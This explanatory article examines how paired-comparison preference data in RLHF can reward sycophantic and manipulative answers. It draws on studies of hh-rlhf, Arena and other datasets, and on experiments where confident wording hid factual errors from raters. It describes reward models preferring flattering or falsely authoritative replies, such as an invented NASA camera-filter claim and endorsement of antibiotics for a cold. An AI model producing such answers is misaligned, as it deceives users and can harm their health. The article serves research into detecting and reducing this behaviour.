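# Why Preference Data from Paired Responses May Reward Subtle Manipulation

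## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Preference training shapes an AI assistant using judgments about which answers people like better. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, but predicting well does not by itself make a program useful to talk to. So developers show a person two answers to the same request, record which one the person prefers, and adjust the model until it gives more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who choose are called raters, and each choice is called a paired comparison.

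The method assumes that the answer people pick is the better one, which is often true. But people also like answers that agree with them, sound confident or feel kind, so a model can get better at pleasing them without getting better at anything else. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that RLHF probably gives a system an incentive to win raters' approval by any means that work, including manipulation, unless something constrains it.

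A user with a cold might find leftover antibiotics and ask an assistant to confirm that they will help. They won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Answer A calls this a sensible plan, promises that the tablets will have the user well in a couple of days, and wishes them a quick recovery. Answer B explains that antibiotics do nothing for a cold and can have side effects. It adds that nobody can tell from a short message whether the illness is a cold, so a lasting fever or trouble breathing would be a reason to see a doctor. A rater who compares A with B is judging a mixed pair, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it.

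### From the prompt to the trained assistant

Developers first train the model on example answers until it can follow instructions and hold a conversation, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then they collect prompts, the requests that users type or might type, and have the model answer each one twice so that the answers can be compared. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that developers prefer to compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because every model has its own patterns of writing.

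A rater reads two answers and chooses one. In an early interface at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, the rater held a conversation with the model and marked a preference between two replies on an eight-point scale, with no option for a tie. Training then reduced that mark to a single bit recording which reply the rater preferred.

Next the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model with one extra output, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Raters never supply the scores. They come from fitting the raters' choices to a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

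P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. The formula can be rearranged to calculate this difference from answer A's win rate, P: rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60 out of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B, the difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

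Training finds that gap by repeatedly adjusting the scores to reduce a quantity called the loss. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's choice. A gap of zero would predict an even split and a gap of 2 would predict 88 wins in 100, so both fit a record of 60 wins in 100 worse than a gap of 0.41 does. In practice, few pairs get a hundred raters and developers typically run through the data only once, so the scores reflect whatever tends to separate preferred responses from rejected ones across the whole dataset.

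The developer then optimizes the assistant against the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average score minus a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers move further from the starting model's. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the score replaces the rater's judgment on prompts that no rater has seen. A developer can also leave the model unchanged, draw N answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a shortcut called best-of-N. Both methods favor answers like A as long as they score higher, and can turn a small bias in raters' choices into a larger one in the assistant's answers.

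Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that it optimizes the same objective by training the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

### What the label leaves out

If A wins, the label on the antibiotics pair records only that A won, so raters who chose it for different reasons produce the same label. One rater may believe that antibiotics cure colds and see no fault in the answer. Another may know better but find B unfriendly and a little preachy. A third may have no opinion about antibiotics and mistake A's certainty for expertise, and a fourth may be in a hurry and read only the opening lines. Lambert lists prefix bias, the outsized influence of an answer's beginning, among the known faults of preference data.

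In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes the reward model as compressing helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, along with the rater's psychology and any influence from how the comparison was framed. The "chosen" answer is the one that a single rater judged better than the other, and it may still be incorrect, since one answer is chosen even when both are wrong.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer helps less than one might expect. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss so that a strong preference would push the two scores further apart. The Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements. Even with a margin, the training signal leaves out the rater's reasons for preferring an answer.

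This matters mainly because raters share some lapses, and shared lapses don't cancel out. If raters' lapses all differed, one person's dislike of preachy answers would offset another's dislike of breezy ones, and over many thousands of pairs correctness could still be the best predictor of which answer wins. Shapira and colleagues treat any systematic bias in a learned reward as reflecting statistical patterns in the feedback used to train it. If most people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, collecting more comparisons from similar people will only measure that preference more precisely.

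A user who wrote the antibiotics question may also judge the answers differently from a hired rater, who has less reason to defend the idea behind it. Lambert asks whether different people should write the prompts and judge the answers to avoid sycophancy, a question he traces to the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Separating the two roles makes long conversations impractical, since somebody has to keep them going in real time.

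### Where manipulation begins

Manipulation is influence that wins belief or approval by exploiting a weakness in judgment instead of giving better reasons. Recent work on AI uses similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as social influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) describes a manipulative output as one that is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, works through biases and mental shortcuts or through misrepresentation, and tends to degrade the person's decision-making. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as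 pressure, and finds difficulties with each.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a definition of manipulation might include incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Preference data bears most directly on incentives, which exist, in their sense, when a behavior increases the reward a system receives during training. If answers like A score higher than answers like B, there is an incentive to produce answers like A, whether or not a particular model ever acts on it.

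Whether manipulation requires intent is more contentious. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reserves the word for influence that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason. One reason to keep some such condition, according to Carroll and colleagues, is that a system would otherwise count as manipulative if it made a covert and harmful move once by chance while trying things out. But they find no consensus on how to measure intent in a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case very close to preference training, in which an algorithm tries many versions of an interface and keeps those that increase some target behavior. The algorithm may well keep features that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them, even though nobody meant to mislead anyone.

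The encyclopedia leaves open what to call the result. A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent is more useful for judging training data, because the effect on the rater is the same with or without intent, and a reward that favors a behavior across many prompts is not a one-off accident.

Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation, since a person who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded. The encyclopedia's counterexamples are guilt trips and nagging, which are obvious to the person being influenced but which most people still call manipulative. The antibiotics pair falls between covert and open influence, because a rater can see that A is friendly but may not notice that they chose it for that reason.

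El-Sayed and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Colds pass by themselves, so a user who follows A may recover within a week and credit the antibiotics. The user's health may have suffered little, but they understand what antibiotics do less well than before.

Honest persuasion also changes minds, but it works through facts and reasons that a person can examine. In Akbulut and colleagues' account, it succeeds only if the evidence withstands that examination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes influence that people do not fully understand from honest argument that lets them endorse their new belief as their own. Answer B is persuasion of this kind. But true statements do not always qualify as honest persuasion. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who tries to keep another person off a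 plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. Some appeals to feeling, meanwhile, are innocent. Graphic warnings about smoking may move people without telling them anything new, and the Stanford Encyclopedia does not consider them obviously manipulative.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when the user needs correction or qualification. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three necessary conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a bid for reassurance; the answer shifts toward it; and the shift makes the answer less accurate or less well calibrated, or leaves out a needed correction. Answer A meets all three. If the user had written that antibiotics are useless against a cold, an answer that agreed would meet only the first two and would be warranted agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also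 separates sycophantic from genuine agreement, and examines only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that mistakes from ignorance are not counted as sycophancy.

Sycophancy and manipulation overlap, but sycophancy concerns how well an answer fits the user's own view, while manipulation concerns how the answer persuades. A confident fabrication about something on which the user has no view can manipulate without flattering anyone. A sycophantic answer can also fail to persuade, as when the rater sees through A and picks B. The difference matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers can measure agreement or missed errors much more easily than they can establish why an answer persuaded someone.

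Li and colleagues do not count politeness, warmth or appropriate empathy as sycophancy unless they make an answer less truthful. El-Sayed and colleagues list politeness and praise among the features that build rapport, and observe that rapport makes people more receptive to good arguments as well as to manipulation. A rough check is to remove the tone and see what remains. Without its warmth and certainty, A only repeats what the user already believes. Adding good wishes to B would not change its case against the tablets.

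Praise becomes manipulative when it replaces an assessment. Telling users that treating a cold early shows good sense makes them feel clever without giving them any reason to think the tablets work. Confident wording is useful when it matches the evidence, because readers need to know how sure they can be. When the wording is more confident than the evidence justifies, a reader who cannot check the claim may mistake confidence for knowledge. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, since the tone may have fooled raters into approving. Warmth becomes a problem when comfort replaces a correction. Li and colleagues count such validation as sycophantic even if the answer contains no false statement.

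El-Sayed and colleagues rate false authority as a more serious risk than rapport-building, but they concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Many answers from assistants will mix the two in this way, so how manipulative a single answer is will often be a matter of degree.

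### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers still pay for human comparisons in 2026, though they mostly keep secret how much they rely on them. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. Companies also collect choices from the public. ChatGPT has shown users two replies side by side. Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of competing models, has built a business on such tests, and Lambert puts its annualized revenue at about $100 million. Companies vary in whether they train on these votes or only use them to measure their models.

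Developers can now build the pairs automatically when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or an instruction to write in lowercase. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI judges, which are language models that replace human raters. But no simple program can check whether a reply to someone with a cold is both honest and humane, so training on such questions still depends on the preferences of human raters or AI judges.

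Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. It is not known how much the latest models rely on human judgments and how much on AI judgments. Labs also seldom publish their instructions to raters. OpenAI published those for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them, but a copy survives because Lambert recovered it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether an assistant reflects its raters' instructions, or trace a habit of agreeing with users to the comparisons that may have produced it.

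## Agreement with the user in public comparison datasets

Researchers have searched a few large public collections of paired comparisons for signs that raters reward agreement. One of the oldest is hh-rlhf, which Anthropic released in 2022. In part of it, crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) chose the more helpful of two replies from a language model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used those choices to find which features of a reply predict that a rater will pick it.

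### Features that predict a rater's choice

The researchers drew 15,000 pairs at random and had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features. Some questions concerned style, such as which reply was funnier, more polite or more concise. Others asked which reply was more truthful, or which agreed better with the beliefs and preferences that the user had stated or implied. Each comparison became a number, f: +1 if reply A had more of the feature, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then gave each feature a weight, w, so that this formula would predict the raters' choices as well as possible:

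P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1f1 + w2f2 + … + w23f23)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the two scores split into 23 parts. The regression was Bayesian, meaning it combined the data with a starting assumption that each weight was probably near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. A feature therefore got a large weight only if the data consistently supported it.

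Using 23 simple features, the formula predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of the pairs left out of the fitting. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, had done only slightly better, at about 72%.

Sharma and colleagues ranked features of replies by how strongly they predicted which reply people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs came first, ahead of an authoritative tone, empathy and relevance to the question. Truthfulness came fifth. No feature had much influence by itself. If two replies were otherwise alike, the strongest feature, with a weight of 0.24, raised a reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%. The ranking shifted a little when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or one of the features. Agreement always stayed near the top, but an authoritative tone sometimes ranked above it.

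These results don't yet show that raters reward sycophancy. GPT-4 wasn't asked whether the user was right, so agreeing with a true belief counts the same as agreeing with a false one. The regression controls for truthfulness, which removes some of the warranted agreement, but only as far as GPT-4 could tell which reply was more truthful.

### Convincing answers to false beliefs

For another test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast about health fads and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. GPT-4 wrote the rest and one of the researchers checked them, though the team warns that a few may be true. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2, an Anthropic model, how likely each was to be true. One of the easiest is that climate change is a hoax, and a harder one is that chameleons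 change color to match any background.

In one example from Sharma and colleagues, the user thinks that the sun looks yellow from space. A bare correction is only that this doesn't seem right. An explained correction adds that the sun looks yellow from Earth because the atmosphere scatters blue light. In the sycophantic reply, the assistant insists that the sun is yellow and claims that filters on NASA's cameras make it look white. To make such replies as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

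Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weaker evidence of a bias toward sycophancy than it seems, because the bare correction gives no reason and a careful rater might well mark it down for that. The model usually scored corrections with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

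Crowdworkers had similar trouble. Five of them, without internet access, judged each pairing of a sycophantic reply with an explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user, so the sycophantic reply wasn't agreeing with anything they had written. A worker who chose the story about NASA's cameras may have already shared the belief, or may have found the invented explanation convincing. In the second case, the reply won approval through false evidence that the worker couldn't check, which is much closer to manipulation than agreement alone.

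Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-N selection, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an experimental version of Claude. As N rose, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Yet the same reward model chose even less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthfulness before the conversation. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about poems and to adjust its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it. The reward favored several qualities besides agreement, so optimizing for it could increase or decrease sycophancy.

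The researchers also used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model they had told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers it picked were still sycophantic. A perfect selector, one that always picks a truthful answer when there is one, would have reduced that to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

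### Small differences in four datasets

People also like answers that spare their feelings, whether or not a fact is in dispute. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *ELEPHANT* and define it as excessively protecting the user's "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. An answer can do so by validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving clear advice, or accepting a doubtful premise. The researchers had GPT-4o check for these habits in preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and in 10,000 random pairs of answers from hh-rlhf.

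In the advice pairs, 38% of preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. In hh-rlhf, the figures were 5% and 4% for validation, and 47% and 41% for indirectness. All four differences were statistically significant. Raters showed no significant preference for answers that accepted the user's framing. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgments by GPT-4 instead of people, so the advice figures don't describe human raters alone.

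Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards social sycophancy, but their labels for the preference data show whether an answer validates the user, not whether the user deserved it. A reply that comforts someone after a death in the family counts as validating, and raters ought to prefer it to a cold one. Part of a five-point gap could come from such cases.

### Checking whether the user was right

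*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) re-examines hh-rlhf with a grader that assesses the user's claim as well as the answers. The team also graded Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes from the Arena website, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries each chose among four answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim.

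The grader is a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It first labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values or faith, or unverifiable. For example, "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, and "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. It then rates each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The researchers use the claim's label and the answer's rating to identify inappropriate agreement, which is when an answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correction.

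In the antibiotics example, the user's claim is invalid. Answer A would score 6 and receive a flag for inappropriate agreement, while B would score 0 and receive none. Explicit agreement with a correct claim would also score 6, but without a flag. An answer that disputed a correct claim would receive a flag for inappropriate pushback.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this method on 299 answers that three of them had labeled by hand. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of the answers. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged the answer and the majority did not, so it flags sycophancy somewhat too often.

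Their main measure is a margin, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column below excludes ties and gives the win rate of the more agreeable answer.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Tied | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
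| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

In every dataset, the most common result was a tie, where both answers were equally agreeable. hh-rlhf has a larger margin than Arena because it had fewer ties. When the answers did differ, raters in both datasets favored the more agreeable one equally often. Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no preference even when the answers differed. Language doesn't explain this, since the margin was just 0.7 points among the dataset's English examples.

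The researchers repeated the grading with two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every margin stayed positive, at 7 to 11 points for hh-rlhf and Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points for Community Alignment. However, any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or on a tie, for only 54% to 61% of pairs. If the graders' mistakes are mostly random, they shrink the margins, and the real preference for agreement is somewhat stronger than measured.

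### How raters treat unwarranted agreement

The margins in the table count all agreement, including agreement with users who were right. They are much smaller when only inappropriate agreement is counted. In hh-rlhf, the grader flagged only the preferred answer in 8.8% of pairs and only the rejected answer in 6.4%, a gap of 2.3 points after rounding. The gap was 2.0 points in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take these small gaps as evidence against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

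But the gaps are small largely because the grader gave both answers the same verdict in more than 80% of pairs. When it flagged only one answer, raters preferred that answer 58% of the time in hh-rlhf, 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The hh-rlhf raters therefore favored inappropriate agreement nearly as strongly as agreement overall. Pairs with one flagged answer are rare, but they closely resemble the mixed pairs that Shapira and colleagues say determine whether a reward model learns to score endorsement above correction.

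Raters also had good reasons to prefer answers that agreed with the user, because some of the answers that disagreed were wrong. When only one answer wrongly disputed a claim, it lost about three times out of four in Arena and about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf. Arena's voters penalized unwarranted disagreement much more heavily than they rewarded unwarranted agreement.

Raters' preference for agreement varied with the type of claim. For valid factual claims, raters in all three datasets preferred the more agreeable answer, by about 14 points in hh-rlhf and Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Arena but fell to 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

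The striking Arena figure comes from one small part of the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every group with more than 100 comparisons, and in a group near that minimum, chance alone could move the margin by about 13 points either way. Community Alignment's annotators also do not resist every kind of false claim. Among US annotators, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points. This figure is also rough, because its 375 comparisons come from only about 125 choices, each of which the researchers split into three pairs.

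### When the person who asks also judges

The datasets differ in who judged the responses and what they had at stake. Arena's voters are members of the public who type their own questions and pick the answer they prefer, so one of the answers may correct a belief they hold. In hh-rlhf, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the requests. They probably had written them, since Anthropic's early interface had raters hold the conversation too, but they did so as paid work and often didn't need the advice. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project designed to capture diverse values. The Meta audit does not report who wrote their prompts.

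Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it may matter whether raters judge answers to their own prompts. A rater could reward agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even if they know that the user is mistaken. A rater could also share the mistake and pick the answer that matches their own belief. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because whoever wrote the false belief usually holds it. Training on such judgments should then produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on judgments by other people. Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

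Some of the Meta results fit the conjecture. Arena, where the user and the judge are the same person, had by far the largest margin for invalid moral claims. The user's tone there is therefore also evidence of the judge's attitude. When users made a valid claim and sounded defensive or settled in their view, the margin was +21.8 points, compared with +13.4 when they seemed open to criticism. When users who seemed open to criticism made an invalid claim, the margin fell to −3.5, so they slightly preferred to be corrected.

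However, the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Arena usually compares answers from two different models, its users make more false claims than those in hh-rlhf, and Community Alignment draws annotators from other countries and offers four answers at a time. Its annotators may also have understood their task differently. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, and measure whether the writers more often choose answers that agree with false claims. It would also need true claims, to check that the strangers aren't simply harsher.

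The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the user rate the responses. This is easy for single questions, because a developer can send stored prompts to new raters. How much it helps probably depends on what the user believes. A stranger has no stake in whether a user's poem is good or who started a family quarrel, but may well share a common misconception, such as that antibiotics cure colds. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were strangers to the user, and they still sometimes chose the false answer.

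Having someone other than the user rate the answers also has a drawback. The user knows best whether an answer addressed the right problem, used a suitable level of detail or respected a genuine preference. A stranger has to guess, so their judgments may be less useful on everything except whether the claim is true.

### Rebalancing the data by validity

Even raters who judge well can produce data that trains a model to be sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but a model may still learn to agree in general. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. In 800 pairs the user is right, and the agreeing answer wins 80% of the time. In the other 200 the user is wrong, and the agreeing answer wins 30% of the time. Raters usually preferred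 the correct answer in both groups, yet the agreeing answer won 700 of the 1,000 comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would learn to favor agreement, including on the antibiotics question.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose that developers check their data by whether the claim is valid, the topic and the user's openness to criticism, then reweight it before training. In the example, giving the two groups equal weight would lower the agreeing answer's win rate from 70% to 55%. Raising the false claims to 60% of the total weight would bring it to 50%, so that agreement alone no longer predicted which answer won. Training would then push the reward model harder to learn which claims are true. If it couldn't learn this, it would at least stop favoring agreement by default, though it would also favor agreement less when users were right.

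Giving more weight to comparisons in which the user is wrong reduces the preference for agreement only if raters prefer corrections in those comparisons. In Arena, raters preferred agreement with false moral claims, so the extra weight would strengthen that preference. A developer could give these comparisons less weight, but the reward model would then have fewer examples of how to answer users who make such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest recruiting more representative raters, which might change which responses are preferred.

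Cheng and colleagues propose showing raters additional answers that are not sycophantic but are polite, truthful and good in other respects. This would help when raters reject a correction because of its tone. A rater who found answer B preachy might choose a friendlier version of it over A, and the label would then mark the truthful answer as preferred. The added answers would help less when a rater believes that the tablets work.

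Rebalancing also relies on a grader to decide which claims are false and which answers wrongly accept them. The three models in the Meta audit disagreed with one another about whether an answer agreed inappropriately in 22% to 29% of cases, so some comparisons would receive the wrong weight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the human choices but trained their model on judgments from AI, so it is still unknown how much rebalancing would change an assistant's behavior.

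## Confident wording and the factual errors raters miss

Reweighting preference data can't correct for errors that raters never noticed. An authoritative tone may make such errors harder to notice, and it was one of the strongest predictors of raters' choices in Sharma and colleagues' analysis.

### Hidden instructions that changed the tone

In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) were among the first to test this on language models. They asked five models to answer how-to questions, summarize news articles and write product descriptions from specifications. They left some requests unchanged and added a hidden instruction to others, telling the model to answer authoritatively, as if it knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if it didn't. Two other instructions asked for technical language or for short words suited to a child.

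This produced 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. Three groups of crowdworkers, with no members in common, rated the answers. One scored quality from 1 to 5, one marked errors, and one rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The instructions might also have changed how often the models were wrong, so the researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 answers, looking for each type of error. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

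| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers flagged an error | Researchers found an error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Of the answers in the three tones, the authoritative ones contained the most factual errors, but crowdworkers flagged the fewest in them. The researchers found about eleven errors in the authoritative answers for every one the crowdworkers flagged, compared with fewer than two in the cautious answers. The crowdworkers missed these errors even though they had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The pattern was the same for answers that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed the article's meaning. Technical language made little difference to how many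 factual errors the crowdworkers flagged.

These gaps are rough estimates. The 300 checked answers were split across five conditions, or about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The researchers also concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

The cautious answers are the hardest to interpret because telling a model to seem unfamiliar with a topic changes the content of its answers as well as their tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the main analysis and reached similar conclusions with them included, but the remaining answers still tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it knew little about the drink and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down for not addressing the question,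 even if they didn't object to the expression of doubt.

### Why assertive answers scored higher

Missed errors do more damage because accuracy doesn't dominate raters' overall scores. In an earlier round with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered an answer's quality score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, and factual errors had a much smaller one. This may be partly because the estimate relied on crowdworkers' own error marks, which miss many errors. One fault also affected how crowdworkers judged others. When the researchers substituted an answer to a different request, crowdworkers more often marked it as factually wrong, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

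In the experiment on tone, assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show that sounding assertive raised the quality scores. A clear and complete answer may sound assertive because it is good, and when the model has little to offer, its vague answer may score low on both. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause because the researchers decided which answers got them. The authoritative instruction raised quality scores slightly and the cautious one produced the lowest scores, but both effects could be partly due to changes in content.

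The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing between answers. Raters saw two answers at once but scored each separately, so nobody had to choose between them, and no group saw an answer alone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes the stronger claim that relative feedback tends to favor assertive answers, but it cites an earlier survey for this and doesn't test it.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Cohere had also tuned Command on preference scores. The comparison is more useful as a sign that a model can score well while sounding less assertive.

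### Changing only the wording

A cleaner test keeps the content the same and changes only a few words. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether it was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers randomly made the tone either hedged, with words such as "might", or confident, with words such as "definitely".

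Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These averages seem to include explanations with no errors, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, as well as worse at catching real ones.

Tone had no measurable effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. This is evidence against the idea that confident wording directly persuades people, though it could still influence them by making errors easier to miss. Participants who missed an error rated their trust about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who caught one. If missing the error caused that difference, a 10-percentage-point fall in detection would raise average trust by only about 0.1 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

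Longer explanations can also make people trust an answer more than they should. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely answers from three older models were to be correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With long explanations, they rated a correct answer above an incorrect one about 54% of the time (guessing would give 50%), compared with 57% when the only explanation was a statement of how sure the model was.

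People's confidence in an answer fell when it opened with "I am not sure" and rose when it opened with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In these cases, people estimated more accurately how likely the answer was to be right, but they did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly themselves.

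People don't always defer to AI. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 and in the AI's at 3.41. They could still have trusted the AI too much if its accuracy didn't justify a 3.41.

### The penalty on doubt in paired choices

Paired comparisons suggest that raters punish doubt more than they reward emphasis. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, including hh-rlhf, for expressions of certainty and uncertainty, and found that plain statements did best. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

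But a plain statement already sounds certain. In a trivia game about capital cities, Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when its answer was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Another version of the game kept score and gave players feedback after each decision. Some players saw five confident wrong answers early on, and their later decisions were right 86% of the time, even though the AI's wording had become reliable. Players who instead saw five needlessly hedged correct answers recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 players.

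The penalty on doubt looks larger in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which used a method that finds differences between paired answers without a preset list of features. In hh-rlhf, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower, after adjusting for length. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers had a win rate 8 points higher. The pattern reversed in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, where answers that gave definitive opinions rather than staying neutral had a win rate 8 points lower.

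These are correlations, and the hh-rlhf result doesn't separate honest doubt from evasion. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results reflect how much people like definite advice and opinions, and can't show whether a definite tone hides factual errors.

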